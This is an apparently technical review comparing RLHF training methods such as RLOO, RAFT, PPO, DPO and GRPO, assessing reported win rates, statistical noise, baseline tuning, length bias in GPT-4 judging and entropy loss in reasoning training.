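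The researchers value low reward variance because a single very bad answer can do harm in safety-critical uses. RLOO's variance was 0.1 lower than RAFT's at each k, a very small difference. PPO had the lowest variance, probably because its answers were so short.

One HH prompt asked why it hurts to stretch too hard. PPO's whole answer was "Stretching too hard can cause muscle soreness or injury." DPO's answer was five sentences long and used the word "minor" six times, but contained little more information. RLOO with k = 4 explained the cause in two sentences and then advised stretching gradually.

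Answer length also makes the win rates harder to interpret. Among the seven online methods, the win rate on HH with Llama rises with answer length, from 32.0% for PPO (16.5 tokens) to 64.1% for RLOO with k = 4 (60.6 tokens). The only exception is RAFT with k = 4, whose answers were slightly longer than those of RLOO with k = 4 but won slightly less often. Longer answers may have been more helpful, since a one-line reply often leaves out something useful. But GPT-4 also tends to favour longer answers, and the HH instructions did not discourage this.

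A judge's bias toward longer answers could have inflated RLOO's lead over RAFT. With k = 2, RLOO won by 3.8 points with answers 11% longer than RAFT's. With k = 4, the lengths were nearly equal and RLOO led by 0.8 points. In this setting, there is little sign of an advantage for RLOO once length is similar. Against DPO, the same bias would have hurt RLOO. DPO's answers were 72% longer than those of RLOO with k = 4, so a judge without a length bias might have given RLOO a wider lead than 2.2 points.

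### How large a difference counts?

The paper reports no error bars on its win rates. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula for a score p on n independent questions that a model gets either right or wrong:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A win rate works the same way if each comparison is either a win or not. For RLOO's 64.1% on 1,000 prompts, the standard error is 1.5 points. Across the table, standard errors range from 1.3 to 1.6 points.

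The standard error of a difference between two models also depends on ρ, the correlation between their results on individual prompts:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

If two models' results were uncorrelated, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.1 points, and a gap would need to be about 4.2 points to be significant at the 5% level. But all the models answered the same prompts and faced the same opponents, some of which are easy for every model to beat, so the correlation ρ is probably positive. The paper doesn't report the prompt-by-prompt results needed to calculate ρ. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually about the same as that of one model's score, which corresponds to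 ρ = 0.5. If that also holds for win rates, a gap of about 3 points would be significant.

By that standard, the leads of RLOO with k = 4 over DPO on TL;DR and on HH with Pythia are unlikely to be chance, but its 2.2-point lead on HH with Llama could be. REINFORCE's win over DPO on TL;DR and its 6.6-point loss to DPO on HH with Llama are also unlikely to be chance. Of RLOO's three leads over RAFT at k = 4, only the one on TL;DR is large enough to meet the standard.

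However, RLOO beat RAFT in all six comparisons. If the two methods were equally good and the comparisons were independent, this would happen about once in 64 times. The comparisons are not fully independent because they share reward models and test prompts, but together they are better evidence for RLOO than the 0.8-point or 1.6-point lead alone.

These calculations cover only the choice of test prompts. Retraining a model with a different random seed can also change its win rate, and Ahmadian and colleagues do not report repeated runs. Gao and colleagues trained DPO three times on TL;DR with Pythia-6.9B and found a standard deviation of 2.0 points, though part of that variation may come from their smaller test of 600 prompts. If retraining alone added 2 points of noise to each model, the standard error of a difference would rise to about 3.2 points, and a gap would need to exceed 6 points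 to be distinguishable from noise.

Under this harsher assumption, RLOO's lead over DPO on TL;DR still holds for both values of k, as does the 8.6-point lead on HH with Pythia at k = 2. The 4.7-point leads no longer hold, and REINFORCE's loss to DPO on HH with Llama only barely holds.

Some of the table's results may reflect such noise. On HH with Pythia, RLOO did 3.9 points better with two samples than with four, although more samples should make its gradient more accurate. RAFT did 4.4 points better with four.

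### How well tuned were the baselines?

The researchers tried learning rates of 1 × 10⁻⁶, 1 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for RLOO and RAFT, but only the first two for PPO and vanilla policy gradient. They report no search for DPO and give one value of β per dataset instead of tuning it for each method. In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) call the study's exploration of such settings "somewhat limited". In their own larger test on the same two datasets, an online version of DPO performed similarly to REINFORCE with a baseline.

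The final learning rate was 1 × 10⁻⁶, the lowest value in the search, so a lower one might have worked better for some or all of the methods. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, Spangher and colleagues found that 1 × 10⁻⁷ was best for both DPO and REINFORCE with a baseline on every task they tried. But Rafailov and colleagues also used 1 × 10⁻⁶ in the original DPO experiments, so it was not an unusual choice for DPO.

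The value of β is another reason for doubt. If DPO used the stated 0.03 on TL;DR, its constraint was less than a third as strong as with the 0.1 that Rafailov and colleagues usually chose. On HH, where β was 0.1, DPO came much closer to RLOO. The HH setup also suited DPO because the SFT model had trained on the chosen responses from the same preference pairs. Either difference, or the task itself, could help explain why DPO's deficit was largest on TL;DR, but the study did not vary them separately.

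An outside result suggests that DPO's score on TL;DR was nonetheless reasonable. Gao and colleagues' DPO runs averaged 68.4%, only 1.8 points above the Cohere team's 66.6%. RLOO with k = 4 would still lead that average by 9.5 points. Gao and colleagues copied their RLOO and REINFORCE figures from the Cohere paper, so their table is a check on the DPO baseline but not a second test of the gap between DPO and those methods.

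RLOO's own score has held up in a partial replication. Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024) describes how the company added RLOO to its open-source training library and trained Pythia-6.9B on TL;DR, starting from another team's SFT and reward models. With k = 2 and GPT-4 as the judge, the model won 78.7% of comparisons, against 74.2% in the original study, even though rounding errors in 16-bit arithmetic caused the program to discard the gradient for 20% to 40% of the data. The 4.5-point gap between two teams using the same algorithm and the same k is almost as large as the gap between RLOO and RAFT at k = 4 in the original study.

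The PPO baseline looks the weakest. Its HH answers with Llama averaged 16.5 tokens, about a quarter as long as RLOO's. In the RAFT experiment by Dong and colleagues, which used the same dataset and an original LLaMA model of the same size, PPO shortened the starting model's responses by only about 12%. On TL;DR, Gao and colleagues quote another team's PPO result of 77.6% with Pythia-6.9B, which is 10 points above the Cohere team's PPO and level with RLOO at k = 4. The starting models and judging may have differed, but Hugging Face also describes RLOO as competitive with PPO. RLOO's 32.1-point lead over PPO on HH with Llama is therefore more likely to reflect a poor PPO run than the true difference between the algorithms.

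The choice of checkpoint may also have helped the online methods. The researchers calculated win rates at the checkpoint with the highest test reward, which they measured on the same prompts they then used for the GPT-4 evaluation. They report test rewards only for the online methods, so it is unclear whether they chose DPO's checkpoint in an equivalent way.

### Compute, judges and over-optimisation

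The study did not match the methods for compute. For each prompt, RLOO and RAFT with k = 4 generated four responses, REINFORCE and PPO generated one, and DPO generated none during training. The comparison of RLOO with RAFT is fair in this respect when k is equal. The comparison with DPO tests which method gives the better model when the developer can generate and score many responses. It does not show which would do better on a fixed budget, where a developer using DPO could put the savings into more preference pairs or a larger model.

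The paper also plots KL divergence from the reference model only for RLOO and RAFT, so it doesn't show how far DPO moved. DPO's divergence could be large. With a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on TL;DR, Gao and colleagues measured 64.3 for DPO and 27.2 for PPO. If DPO drifted as far in the Cohere runs, it got a lower win rate than RLOO despite changing the model more, which would strengthen the case for RLOO. In that case, DPO might also have done better with a stronger constraint.

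GPT-4 judged the answers without any human evaluation, and Ahmadian and colleagues say they did not measure how well its verdicts matched human preferences. The differences between answers could be subtle. For one Reddit post about caffeine, the summaries by RLOO and RAFT with k = 4 began with the same sentence and then differed in only a few details. Human judgements would be most useful on HH, where answer lengths varied widely and GPT-4 had no instruction to value concision.

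The researchers also deferred the study of over-optimisation to later work. This particularly affects the RLOO results, because a method that is better at raising the reward can also exploit the reward model's errors sooner. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest reward does not prevent this, since over-optimisation can begin before the reward peaks. The drop from 47.6% to 43.7% when RLOO went from two samples to four on HH with Pythia could be an early case of over-optimisation, but it could equally be noise from a single training run. Distinguishing the two would require repeated runs, with a second reward model or human judges scoring checkpoints during training.

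## Do later tests show that online RL beats DPO?

Online reinforcement learning beats ordinary offline DPO in most later tests, by margins ranging from less than one point to more than twenty, but DPO wins some comparisons. Nearly all of these tests compare whole pipelines, so they don't show whether the data or the loss caused the difference.

The first large tests, in 2024, used PPO. PPO uses a value network and clipping, so these tests give only indirect evidence about REINFORCE-style methods.

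### Tuned PPO on dialogue, safety and code

For dialogue, Xu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on the HH data and used GPT-4 to compare the models' answers directly. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, and rated the rest as ties. A reward model not used in training gave average scores of 0.532 to the SFT model, 0.611 to DPO and 0.718 to PPO. But against the dataset's chosen responses, PPO won 57% of the time and DPO 55%, so the size of PPO's lead depends heavily on which responses the models are compared with.

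Their safety test used SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels each response for both helpfulness and safety. DPO's result depended on how the researchers prepared its data. Starting from a model fine-tuned on general instructions, DPO gave safe answers 55.4% of the time and PPO 99.5%. Fine-tuning first on the dataset's safe responses raised DPO to 71.8%. Removing pairs with two unsafe responses raised it to 80.8%, and then removing pairs with two safe responses raised it to 95.8%. That last step also made the model much less helpful. An iterative form of DPO, which labels new responses from the latest model, reached 99.9% but was still far less helpful than PPO.

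The code experiments used verifiable rewards from test cases. APPS is a set of programming problems at three levels of difficulty. It has no preference pairs, so the researchers sampled five programs per problem, labelled them using the test cases, and trained iterative DPO on the labelled programs. The table shows the percentage of introductory problems solved in at least one of five attempts.

| Code Llama model | SFT | Iterative DPO | PPO |
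|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30.0 | 20.9 | 29.4 |
| 13B | 33.7 | 33.0 | 36.4 |
| 34B | 38.6 | 34.2 | 44.4 |

PPO beat DPO at every size, but at 7B neither method improved on SFT. PPO's success also depended on tuning. Without the three changes that Xu and colleagues recommend, PPO cut the 34B model's score from 38.6% to 18.0%, well below iterative DPO's score. But on dialogue, PPO had a reward of 0.706 even without tuning, so tuning explains little of PPO's lead there.

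The widest gap came from CodeContests, a harder set of programming problems. PPO raised the 34B model's success rate from 15.2% to 22.4%, compared with 0% for ordinary DPO and 3.2% for iterative DPO. After one pass through the data, the DPO model wrote meaningless code. This shows that DPO can fail badly on such data, but it is weak evidence of how large the gap is when both methods produce a working model.

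### Identical preference data

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a smaller gap in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, which compared the two methods on the same preference data. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an open chat model based on Llama 2, and used five datasets with at most 60,908 pairs each. PPO's reward model trained on the same pairs as DPO, and PPO's policy sampled responses to the same prompts. They tested each model on 11 benchmarks in six categories.

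PPO had the higher average on all five datasets, but by only 0.7 points overall. The table shows PPO's score minus DPO's.

| Preference data | All categories | Coding | Safety | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | +0.6 | +4.0 | +0.6 | −2.0 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | +1.2 | +0.5 | +12.1 | −2.7 |
| HH | +0.1 | +1.7 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| Nectar | +0.3 | +6.6 | −0.7 | −8.0 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.2 | +1.8 | −0.1 | +2.2 |
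| Mean | +0.7 | +2.9 | +2.3 | −2.5 |

PPO's lead in coding is the most consistent. More than half of it came from DPO lowering the score, from the SFT model's 45.1 to an average of 43.5, while the PPO models averaged 46.4. PPO's lead in safety came almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, whose volunteers seem to have preferred more toxic answers. On that dataset, the safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. The two methods scored nearly the same in safety on the other four datasets. DPO was more truthful on four of the five datasets.

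PPO also led by 1.3 points on reasoning, perhaps because its models more often wrote out their steps before answering. It led by 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, but by only 0.1 points across the whole instruction-following category.

Ivison and colleagues describe PPO's average gain as statistically significant, but the choice of data affected scores far more. Across 14 datasets, DPO models' average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. A developer with poor preference data would gain more by replacing the data than by switching from DPO to PPO.

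### RLOO against DPO in 23 languages

Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) tested RLOO itself in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*. The work came from Cohere, and four of its six authors, including Ahmadian, had also worked on the original REINFORCE study. The experiment used a different model and task, but it is not an independent replication.

The researchers trained Aya 23 8B, a 23-language model with no previous preference training. They translated about 50,000 English prompts into the other 22 languages and collected two responses to each from Cohere's larger Command models. One response was usually a machine translation of an English answer, and the other was written directly in the target language. A Cohere reward model ranked the pairs for DPO and scored the responses generated during RLOO training, which used k = 2. GPT-4-Turbo compared each trained model's responses with the original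 Aya's on 200 test prompts per language.

The table gives the percentage of wins. A score below 50% can still be an improvement, because the judge could call a tie.

| Training data | DPO, all languages | RLOO, all languages | DPO, English | RLOO, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only, 50,000 prompts | 43.3 | 46.4 | 52.0 | 47.5 |
| 5 languages, 50,000 prompts | 43.8 | 54.4 | 50.5 | 55.5 |
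| 23 languages, 50,000 prompts | 47.0 | 54.0 | 44.5 | 53.0 |
| 23 languages, 230,000 prompts | 50.2 | 53.4 | 57.5 | 53.0 |

RLOO outperformed DPO on average with each of the four datasets. The paper highlights the widest gap, 10.6 points, but the best RLOO model beat the best DPO model by only 4.2 points. RLOO's clearest advantage was in languages missing from the training data. After training on five languages, it won 54.9% of comparisons in the other 18, compared with 43.3% for DPO.

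In English, DPO led by 4.5 points with two of the four datasets. With only 200 test prompts, one model's win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so those leads could be due to chance. DPO also scored 0.5 and 1.0 points higher on two multilingual tests of knowledge and arithmetic.

This study tuned DPO more carefully than the earlier Cohere one, searching over learning rates and β for both methods and choosing different settings for each. DPO's best β, 0.5, was the highest value tried, so an even stronger constraint might have helped it. The source of the preference pairs may have mattered more. In 91% of them, the reward model scored the translated answer lower, so DPO mostly learned to tell translated text from text written directly in the language. RLOO was trained on scores for Aya's own answers, whatever their faults.

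On the largest dataset, RLOO's quality dropped sharply after half a pass through the data, possibly because the policy had begun to exploit the reward model. The 53.4% in the table doesn't reflect this drop because Dang and colleagues report the best checkpoint. A developer would need to monitor training to find that checkpoint and get the same result.

### Larger models and newer comparisons

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) describes training Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on one preference dataset with three versions of the DPO loss, two rounds of PPO, and REINFORCE. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) cites this work as evidence that RLOO does "substantially better" than PPO and DPO with similar data, and uses only RLOO for its own models.

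Those later models show how much an online method depends on its reward model. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 62.4 on Arena-Hard before training. RLOO raised the score to 87.0 with an English reward model but only to 69.8 with a multilingual one. The two runs also used different training prompts. The 17-point difference between them is larger than any of RLOO's leads over DPO in the Cohere studies.

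He, Qu and colleagues (2026) made the broadest direct comparison in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*. They trained Qwen2-7B on TL;DR summarisation and on the helpful and harmless parts of HH separately. A larger Qwen model supplied the feedback during training. GPT-4-Turbo then compared each trained model with its SFT starting point on 1,000 test prompts. The table shows win rates averaged over three runs.

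| Method | Summarisation | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, offline | 67.2 | 81.3 | 77.9 | 75.5 |
| SimPO, offline | 64.6 | 86.5 | 68.3 | 73.1 |
| PPO | 72.9 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 78.8 |
| RLOO | 77.6 | 88.0 | 85.0 | 83.5 |
| DPO, online | 78.5 | 88.9 | 83.6 | 83.6 |
| GRPO | 83.0 | 86.9 | 85.5 | 85.2 |

RLOO beat offline DPO on all three tasks, by 10.4, 6.6 and 7.1 points. The reported uncertainty is at most 1.9 points for any of these scores, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the differences. The lead on summarisation is close to the 11.3 points in the original Cohere study, although the model, feedback and research team were all different. PPO's lead over offline DPO was smaller, and on helpfulness PPO scored slightly lower than offline DPO.

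But the methods did not get equal tuning. He and colleagues tried five values of β for RLOO and six for GRPO, but only one for DPO, 0.1, which came from another team's work. This could matter, judging by the results for SimPO, an offline variant of DPO that needs no reference model. They tuned SimPO on helpfulness, where it came within 1.5 points of RLOO and almost matched GRPO. They kept the same settings for the other two tasks, where it did worse than DPO.

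The feedback also differed in quality. The larger Qwen model scored each response for the reinforcement-learning methods and chose between two responses for the preference methods. On harmlessness, the scores agreed with human judgements 73.9% of the time, and the direct choices 67.2%. This difference can't fully explain why offline DPO did worse, since online DPO also learned from direct choices and matched RLOO.

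GRPO's lead over RLOO is less certain. In a second set of runs with Qwen2.5-7B, a different source of feedback and GPT-5.1 as the judge, RLOO averaged 76.7% and GRPO 75.2%. Those runs did not include DPO.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) also reports a wide gap, with SGRPO, a relative of GRPO, beating DPO by 8.9 percentage points on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. None of the 20 modified DPO losses in the study beat the original across 100 runs after correction for multiple comparisons, so changing the offline loss looks unlikely to close the gap. However, the paper finds that the ranking of methods can reverse as models grow, so the gap may not hold for larger ones.

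### Where DPO did as well or better

Which method wins can depend on the starting model. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) compares DPO with training directly on a reward, using HH dialogue and models from the Qwen and Gemma families. The table gives each model's win rate against the original instruction-tuned model from its family, excluding ties.

| Training | Qwen | Gemma |
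|---|---|---|
| DPO from the original model | 46.9 | 47.1 |
| Direct reward from the original model | 72.4 | 68.4 |
| SFT only | 79.0 | 50.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 82.0 | 54.2 |
| SFT, then direct reward | 73.8 | 75.9 |

Direct reward training led by 21 to 26 points in three of the four pairings, but DPO led by 8.2 points on Qwen after SFT. SFT alone had reached 79.0% in that pairing. DPO raised the score by three points, and direct reward training lowered it by five. In both families, DPO did better after SFT than without it, which fits the finding by Xu and colleagues that extra fine-tuning on the dataset's own responses helps DPO.

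These percentages come from separate comparisons against a common opponent, so they don't show how often one method's answers would beat the other's. Leaving out ties also makes some differences look larger. For Gemma, 507 of the 800 comparisons between DPO and the original model were ties.

The case for DPO in Zeng and Huang (2026), in *StatLLaMA*, rests on stability. They adapted LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct to statistics, using LoRA instead of training the full model. They found GRPO too sensitive to its settings and chose DPO for the final version. Only one of their SFT models went through both methods, with these percentages of correct answers:

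| Training after the same SFT stage | GSM8K (mathematics) | AP Statistics | ARC (general science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 39.7 | 40.4 |
| DPO | 57.9 | 40.1 | 40.3 |
| GRPO, first setting | 55.4 | 40.1 | 39.9 |
| GRPO, second setting | 54.0 | 40.4 | 39.9 |
| GRPO, third setting | 57.2 | 40.1 | 35.3 |

GRPO lost points under every setting, up to 4.5 on mathematics and 5 on science. DPO's advantage here was that none of its scores moved by as much as one point. On statistics, the target subject, all four trained models scored within one question of each other on a 287-question benchmark.

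DPO's best result came from a different SFT model, where it raised the mathematics score from 54.6% to 59.0% and the science score from 40.6% to 41.8%. Zeng and Huang didn't try GRPO on that model. On a third SFT model, which they didn't train with DPO, GRPO slightly improved all three scores. DPO also had the advantage of training on response pairs written by a stronger model, Google's Gemini. The study supports DPO as the safer choice for a small team with good response pairs and little time for tuning, but it doesn't show that DPO can achieve higher scores than GRPO when both are well tuned. Its benchmarks also measure correctness rather than human preference.

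DPO had a small lead in another specialised setting. In *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model turns instructions into plans for a separate agent to carry out. The agent succeeded 21% of the time when the planner was trained with DPO and 18% with GRPO. The paper attributes this to reward sizes varying between instructions, while DPO only needs to rank plans for the same instruction. This explanation is not fully convincing, because GRPO already removes such differences by scaling rewards within each prompt.

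The two methods can also work in sequence. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models to turn requests such as "make it warmer" into two numerical loudspeaker settings. With a weak constraint, DPO models stopped producing answers in the required format. GRPO models kept the format even with no KL penalty, because answers that broke it received a low reward. The best results came from GRPO followed by DPO on pairs drawn mostly from the GRPO model's own answers. The DPO stage also used some of the best settings from a grid search, which GRPO was not given, so the extra gain is not due to the DPO loss alone.

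### The comparisons side by side

A positive gap in this table means the online method did better. The scores come from different benchmarks, so the sizes of the gaps are not directly comparable between rows.

| Study | Online method | Gap over DPO, in points | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | PPO | +12 in direct dialogue comparisons (42% to 30%); +22.4 on CodeContests | The DPO model for CodeContests had collapsed |
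| Ivison and colleagues | PPO | +0.7 on average | One starting model; no REINFORCE-style method |
| Dang and colleagues | RLOO, k = 2 | +3.1 to +10.6 across languages; −4.5 to +8.5 in English | DPO's pairs came from other models; same laboratory as the 2024 study |
| He and colleagues | RLOO and GRPO | +8.1 and +9.7 on average | β tuned for the online methods but not for DPO |
| *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* | SGRPO | +8.9 at 1.5 billion parameters | Rankings can reverse with model size |
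| *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* | Direct reward training | −8.2 to +25.5 | No direct match between the methods; ties left out |
| Zeng and Huang | GRPO | −0.7 to −3.9 on mathematics; 0 to +0.3 on statistics | DPO's best starting model never tried with GRPO |
| *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* | GRPO | −3 in success rate | One narrow task and a small gap |

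## Do later tests show that policy gradients beat RAFT?

Policy gradients beat RAFT in most later tests, by margins from almost nothing to more than ten points. The margin is usually small when RAFT draws fresh samples throughout training and uses GRPO's clipping, but it is large when developers sample only once. In the 2024 test, RLOO beat RAFT by 0.8 to 4.7 points with four samples per prompt.

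Most of the later tests use mathematics problems with verifiable rewards, so they are better evidence about the algorithms than about human preferences. Ahmadian and colleagues had argued that RAFT performs worse when a reward model ranks the wrong response first. A program that checks answers rarely makes that mistake, which largely removes one of RAFT's main weaknesses. The program also lets RAFT skip a prompt when every sample is wrong, instead of training on the highest-ranked wrong response.

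### RAFT as a policy gradient

With right-or-wrong rewards, RAFT usually keeps every correct response instead of one. Yao and colleagues point out that this makes it a special case of REINFORCE. If a correct response earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, REINFORCE without a baseline gives correct responses a weight of 1 and ignores the rest, as RAFT does.

Let p be the probability that the policy answers a prompt correctly. Training only on correct responses, or only pushing down wrong ones, then gives the same average update:

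$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}_{\text{correct}}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big]=\nabla_\theta p, \qquad -\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}_{\text{wrong}}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big]=-\nabla_\theta(1-p)=\nabla_\theta p$$

So with completely fresh samples, wrong answers change the noise in training but not its average direction. The mean squared weight on a response is a rough measure of that noise. The table scales each method so that its average update is ∇p.

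| Success rate p | Correct responses only | Wrong responses only | Rewards of ±1, no baseline | Baseline equal to p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

Training on correct responses is noisiest on prompts the policy already solves, and training on wrong responses is noisiest on prompts it nearly always fails. A baseline reduces the noise in both cases.

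### RAFT++ against GRPO

Xiong and colleagues made the main comparison in April 2025. Two of RAFT's inventors were among the study's main contributors. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on about 860,000 mathematics problems, using 1,024 prompts per iteration and sampling four responses to each. They tuned the batch sizes and learning rate for every method. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem.

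| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4 | 28.5 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8 | not reported |

RAFT++ adds two parts of PPO to RAFT. To correct for samples that go out of date between updates, it uses an *importance weight*, s_t, which is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. For each correct response y, RAFT++ maximises:

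$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\min\big(s_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(s_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\big)$$

With ε = 0.2, a token that started at probability 0.50 stops contributing once it passes 0.60. The resulting loss is essentially GRPO's with a weight of 1 on correct responses and 0 on wrong ones, so comparing the two methods mainly tests how they weight responses.

GRPO beat plain RAFT by 4.0 points on Qwen and 2.5 on Llama. It beat RAFT++ by only 0.2 and 0.8 points, which is too little to show which method is better without repeated runs. So most of RAFT's deficit came from how it reused its samples, not from ignoring wrong answers.

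REINFORCE did worse than RAFT++ on both models, and worse than plain RAFT on Llama. But this version of REINFORCE used rewards of +1 and −1 with no baseline, so its result is weak evidence about RLOO. GRPO is the closest method to RLOO in the table.

Yao and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the first comparison, ran a second one on five mathematics benchmarks and got similar results. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GRPO scored 38.1 and RAFT++ scored 36.4. With the 7B model, both scored 49.1.

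### Does clipping matter after all?

When Xiong and colleagues kept RAFT++'s importance weights but removed the clipping, the method did worse than plain RAFT. They present this as evidence against Ahmadian and colleagues, who had found clipping rare and unnecessary. They attribute the worse result to the few cases where a token's probability has changed a lot, because an unclipped importance weight can then produce a very large update.

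In *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion with small models. They removed clipping from GRPO and called the result RGRA (REINFORCE with Group Relative Advantage). RGRA beat GRPO in 17 of 27 comparisons.

The two findings are compatible because RGRA also drops the importance weights, so it has no large ratios to clip. Plain RAFT, which uses neither importance weights nor clipping, also beat RAFT++ without clipping. Clipping is therefore most useful when a method reuses its samples and uses importance weights to correct for changes in the policy since they were generated.

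### Why RAFT starts fast and then slows down

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for roughly the first 100 iterations, but then it slowed and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues link the slowdown to a loss of *entropy*, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. RAFT++'s entropy fell much faster than GRPO's on both models. A policy with low entropy keeps writing similar solutions, so it rarely finds a better one.

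The noise calculation suggests how this happens. Suppose a policy has two correct solutions to a problem, each with a probability of 50%. Its accuracy is already 100%, so RAFT's average update is zero. But if RAFT samples the first solution more often in one batch, fine-tuning makes that solution more likely, and the next batch will probably contain even more of it. Over many batches, this can eliminate the second solution by chance. GRPO and RLOO make no update here because all the samples are correct. As accuracy rises, such prompts make up a growing share of RAFT's training data.

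*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect for single tokens. Suppose three possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the policy samples the first. If the answer is correct, the update raises that token's *logit* (its score before conversion to a probability) and lowers the other two in a ratio of 3 to 2, even if they would also lead to correct answers. If the answer is wrong, the update lowers the first token's logit and raises the other two in the same ratio. The first token then loses probability and the alternatives gain it, with the larger logit increase going to the one that was already more probable.

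They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems from MATH, using only correct responses, only wrong ones, or both. They then measured each model's *pass@n*, the share of problems it solves at least once in n attempts.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 | AMC23, pass@1 | AMC23, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
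| Correct responses only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong responses only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |

With one attempt, training on correct responses scored 2.2 points below GRPO on MATH and slightly above it on the two smaller benchmarks. With 256 attempts, it scored below both GRPO and the untrained model on all three. A single-attempt test can therefore miss most of the damage from lost diversity.

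Other experiments also show this loss of entropy. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that entropy falls rapidly when training uses only correct responses, and *EAPO* (2026) reports the same in open-ended question answering with Qwen3-8B.

Raising RAFT++'s upper clipping limit partly fixes the problem. On Llama, Xiong and colleagues raised it from 0.2 to 0.28, which lets unlikely tokens gain more probability. Entropy became more stable, and the modified version beat the original later in training. Yao and colleagues also used a higher upper limit for RAFT++ in their comparison, which ended in a tie.

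### What do wrong answers contribute?

Training on wrong answers can help or hurt, depending on the circumstances. Xiong and colleagues tested modified versions of REINFORCE on Llama and got the largest improvement from dropping prompts for which all four sampled answers were wrong. On such a prompt, with rewards of ±1 and no baseline, REINFORCE lowers the probability of all four answers and has no correct answer to learn from.

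Dropping prompts with only correct samples made little difference by itself. Dropping both these and the prompts with only wrong samples produced Reinforce-Rej, which matched GRPO's accuracy while staying closer to the starting model. Also dividing rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, added almost nothing. Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE comes mainly from ignoring prompts whose samples are all wrong.

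Filtering alone can't account for the whole improvement. Subtracting each prompt's mean reward also gives zero weight to prompts with only wrong samples, but in the same paper, that version of REINFORCE did not achieve a higher reward and drifted further from the starting model.

Training only on wrong responses can be enough if the policy already has good alternatives. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, this nearly matched GRPO on MATH with one attempt and beat it with 256. Their Weighted-REINFORCE method, which trains on both correct and wrong responses but gives correct ones a tenth of the usual weight, scored 76.6 with one attempt and 96.7 with 256.

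In *RL in Name Only?*, training on wrong responses worked on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, but models trained this way scored zero on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine numbers to reach a target. Because the starting models could solve almost no Countdown puzzles, lowering the probability of one wrong answer mostly raised the probability of other wrong answers.

The quality of the wrong answers matters too. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites work by Hamdan and Yuret in which models learned much more from near-misses than from random errors. A final-answer check gives the same reward to a solution with one arithmetic slip as to complete nonsense, and the update then lowers the probability of the near-miss's correct steps along with the wrong one.

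### Tests on smaller models and other tasks

*RL in Name Only?* compares GRPO with fine-tuning on filtered samples from the current policy. The "correct only" version is close to RAFT, while the "both" version also lowers the probability of wrong responses, with equal weight.

| Model | GSM8K, GRPO | GSM8K, correct only | GSM8K, both | Countdown, GRPO | Countdown, correct only | Countdown, both |
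|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 55.9 | 51.7 | 55.7 | 37.7 | 44.0 | 37.9 |
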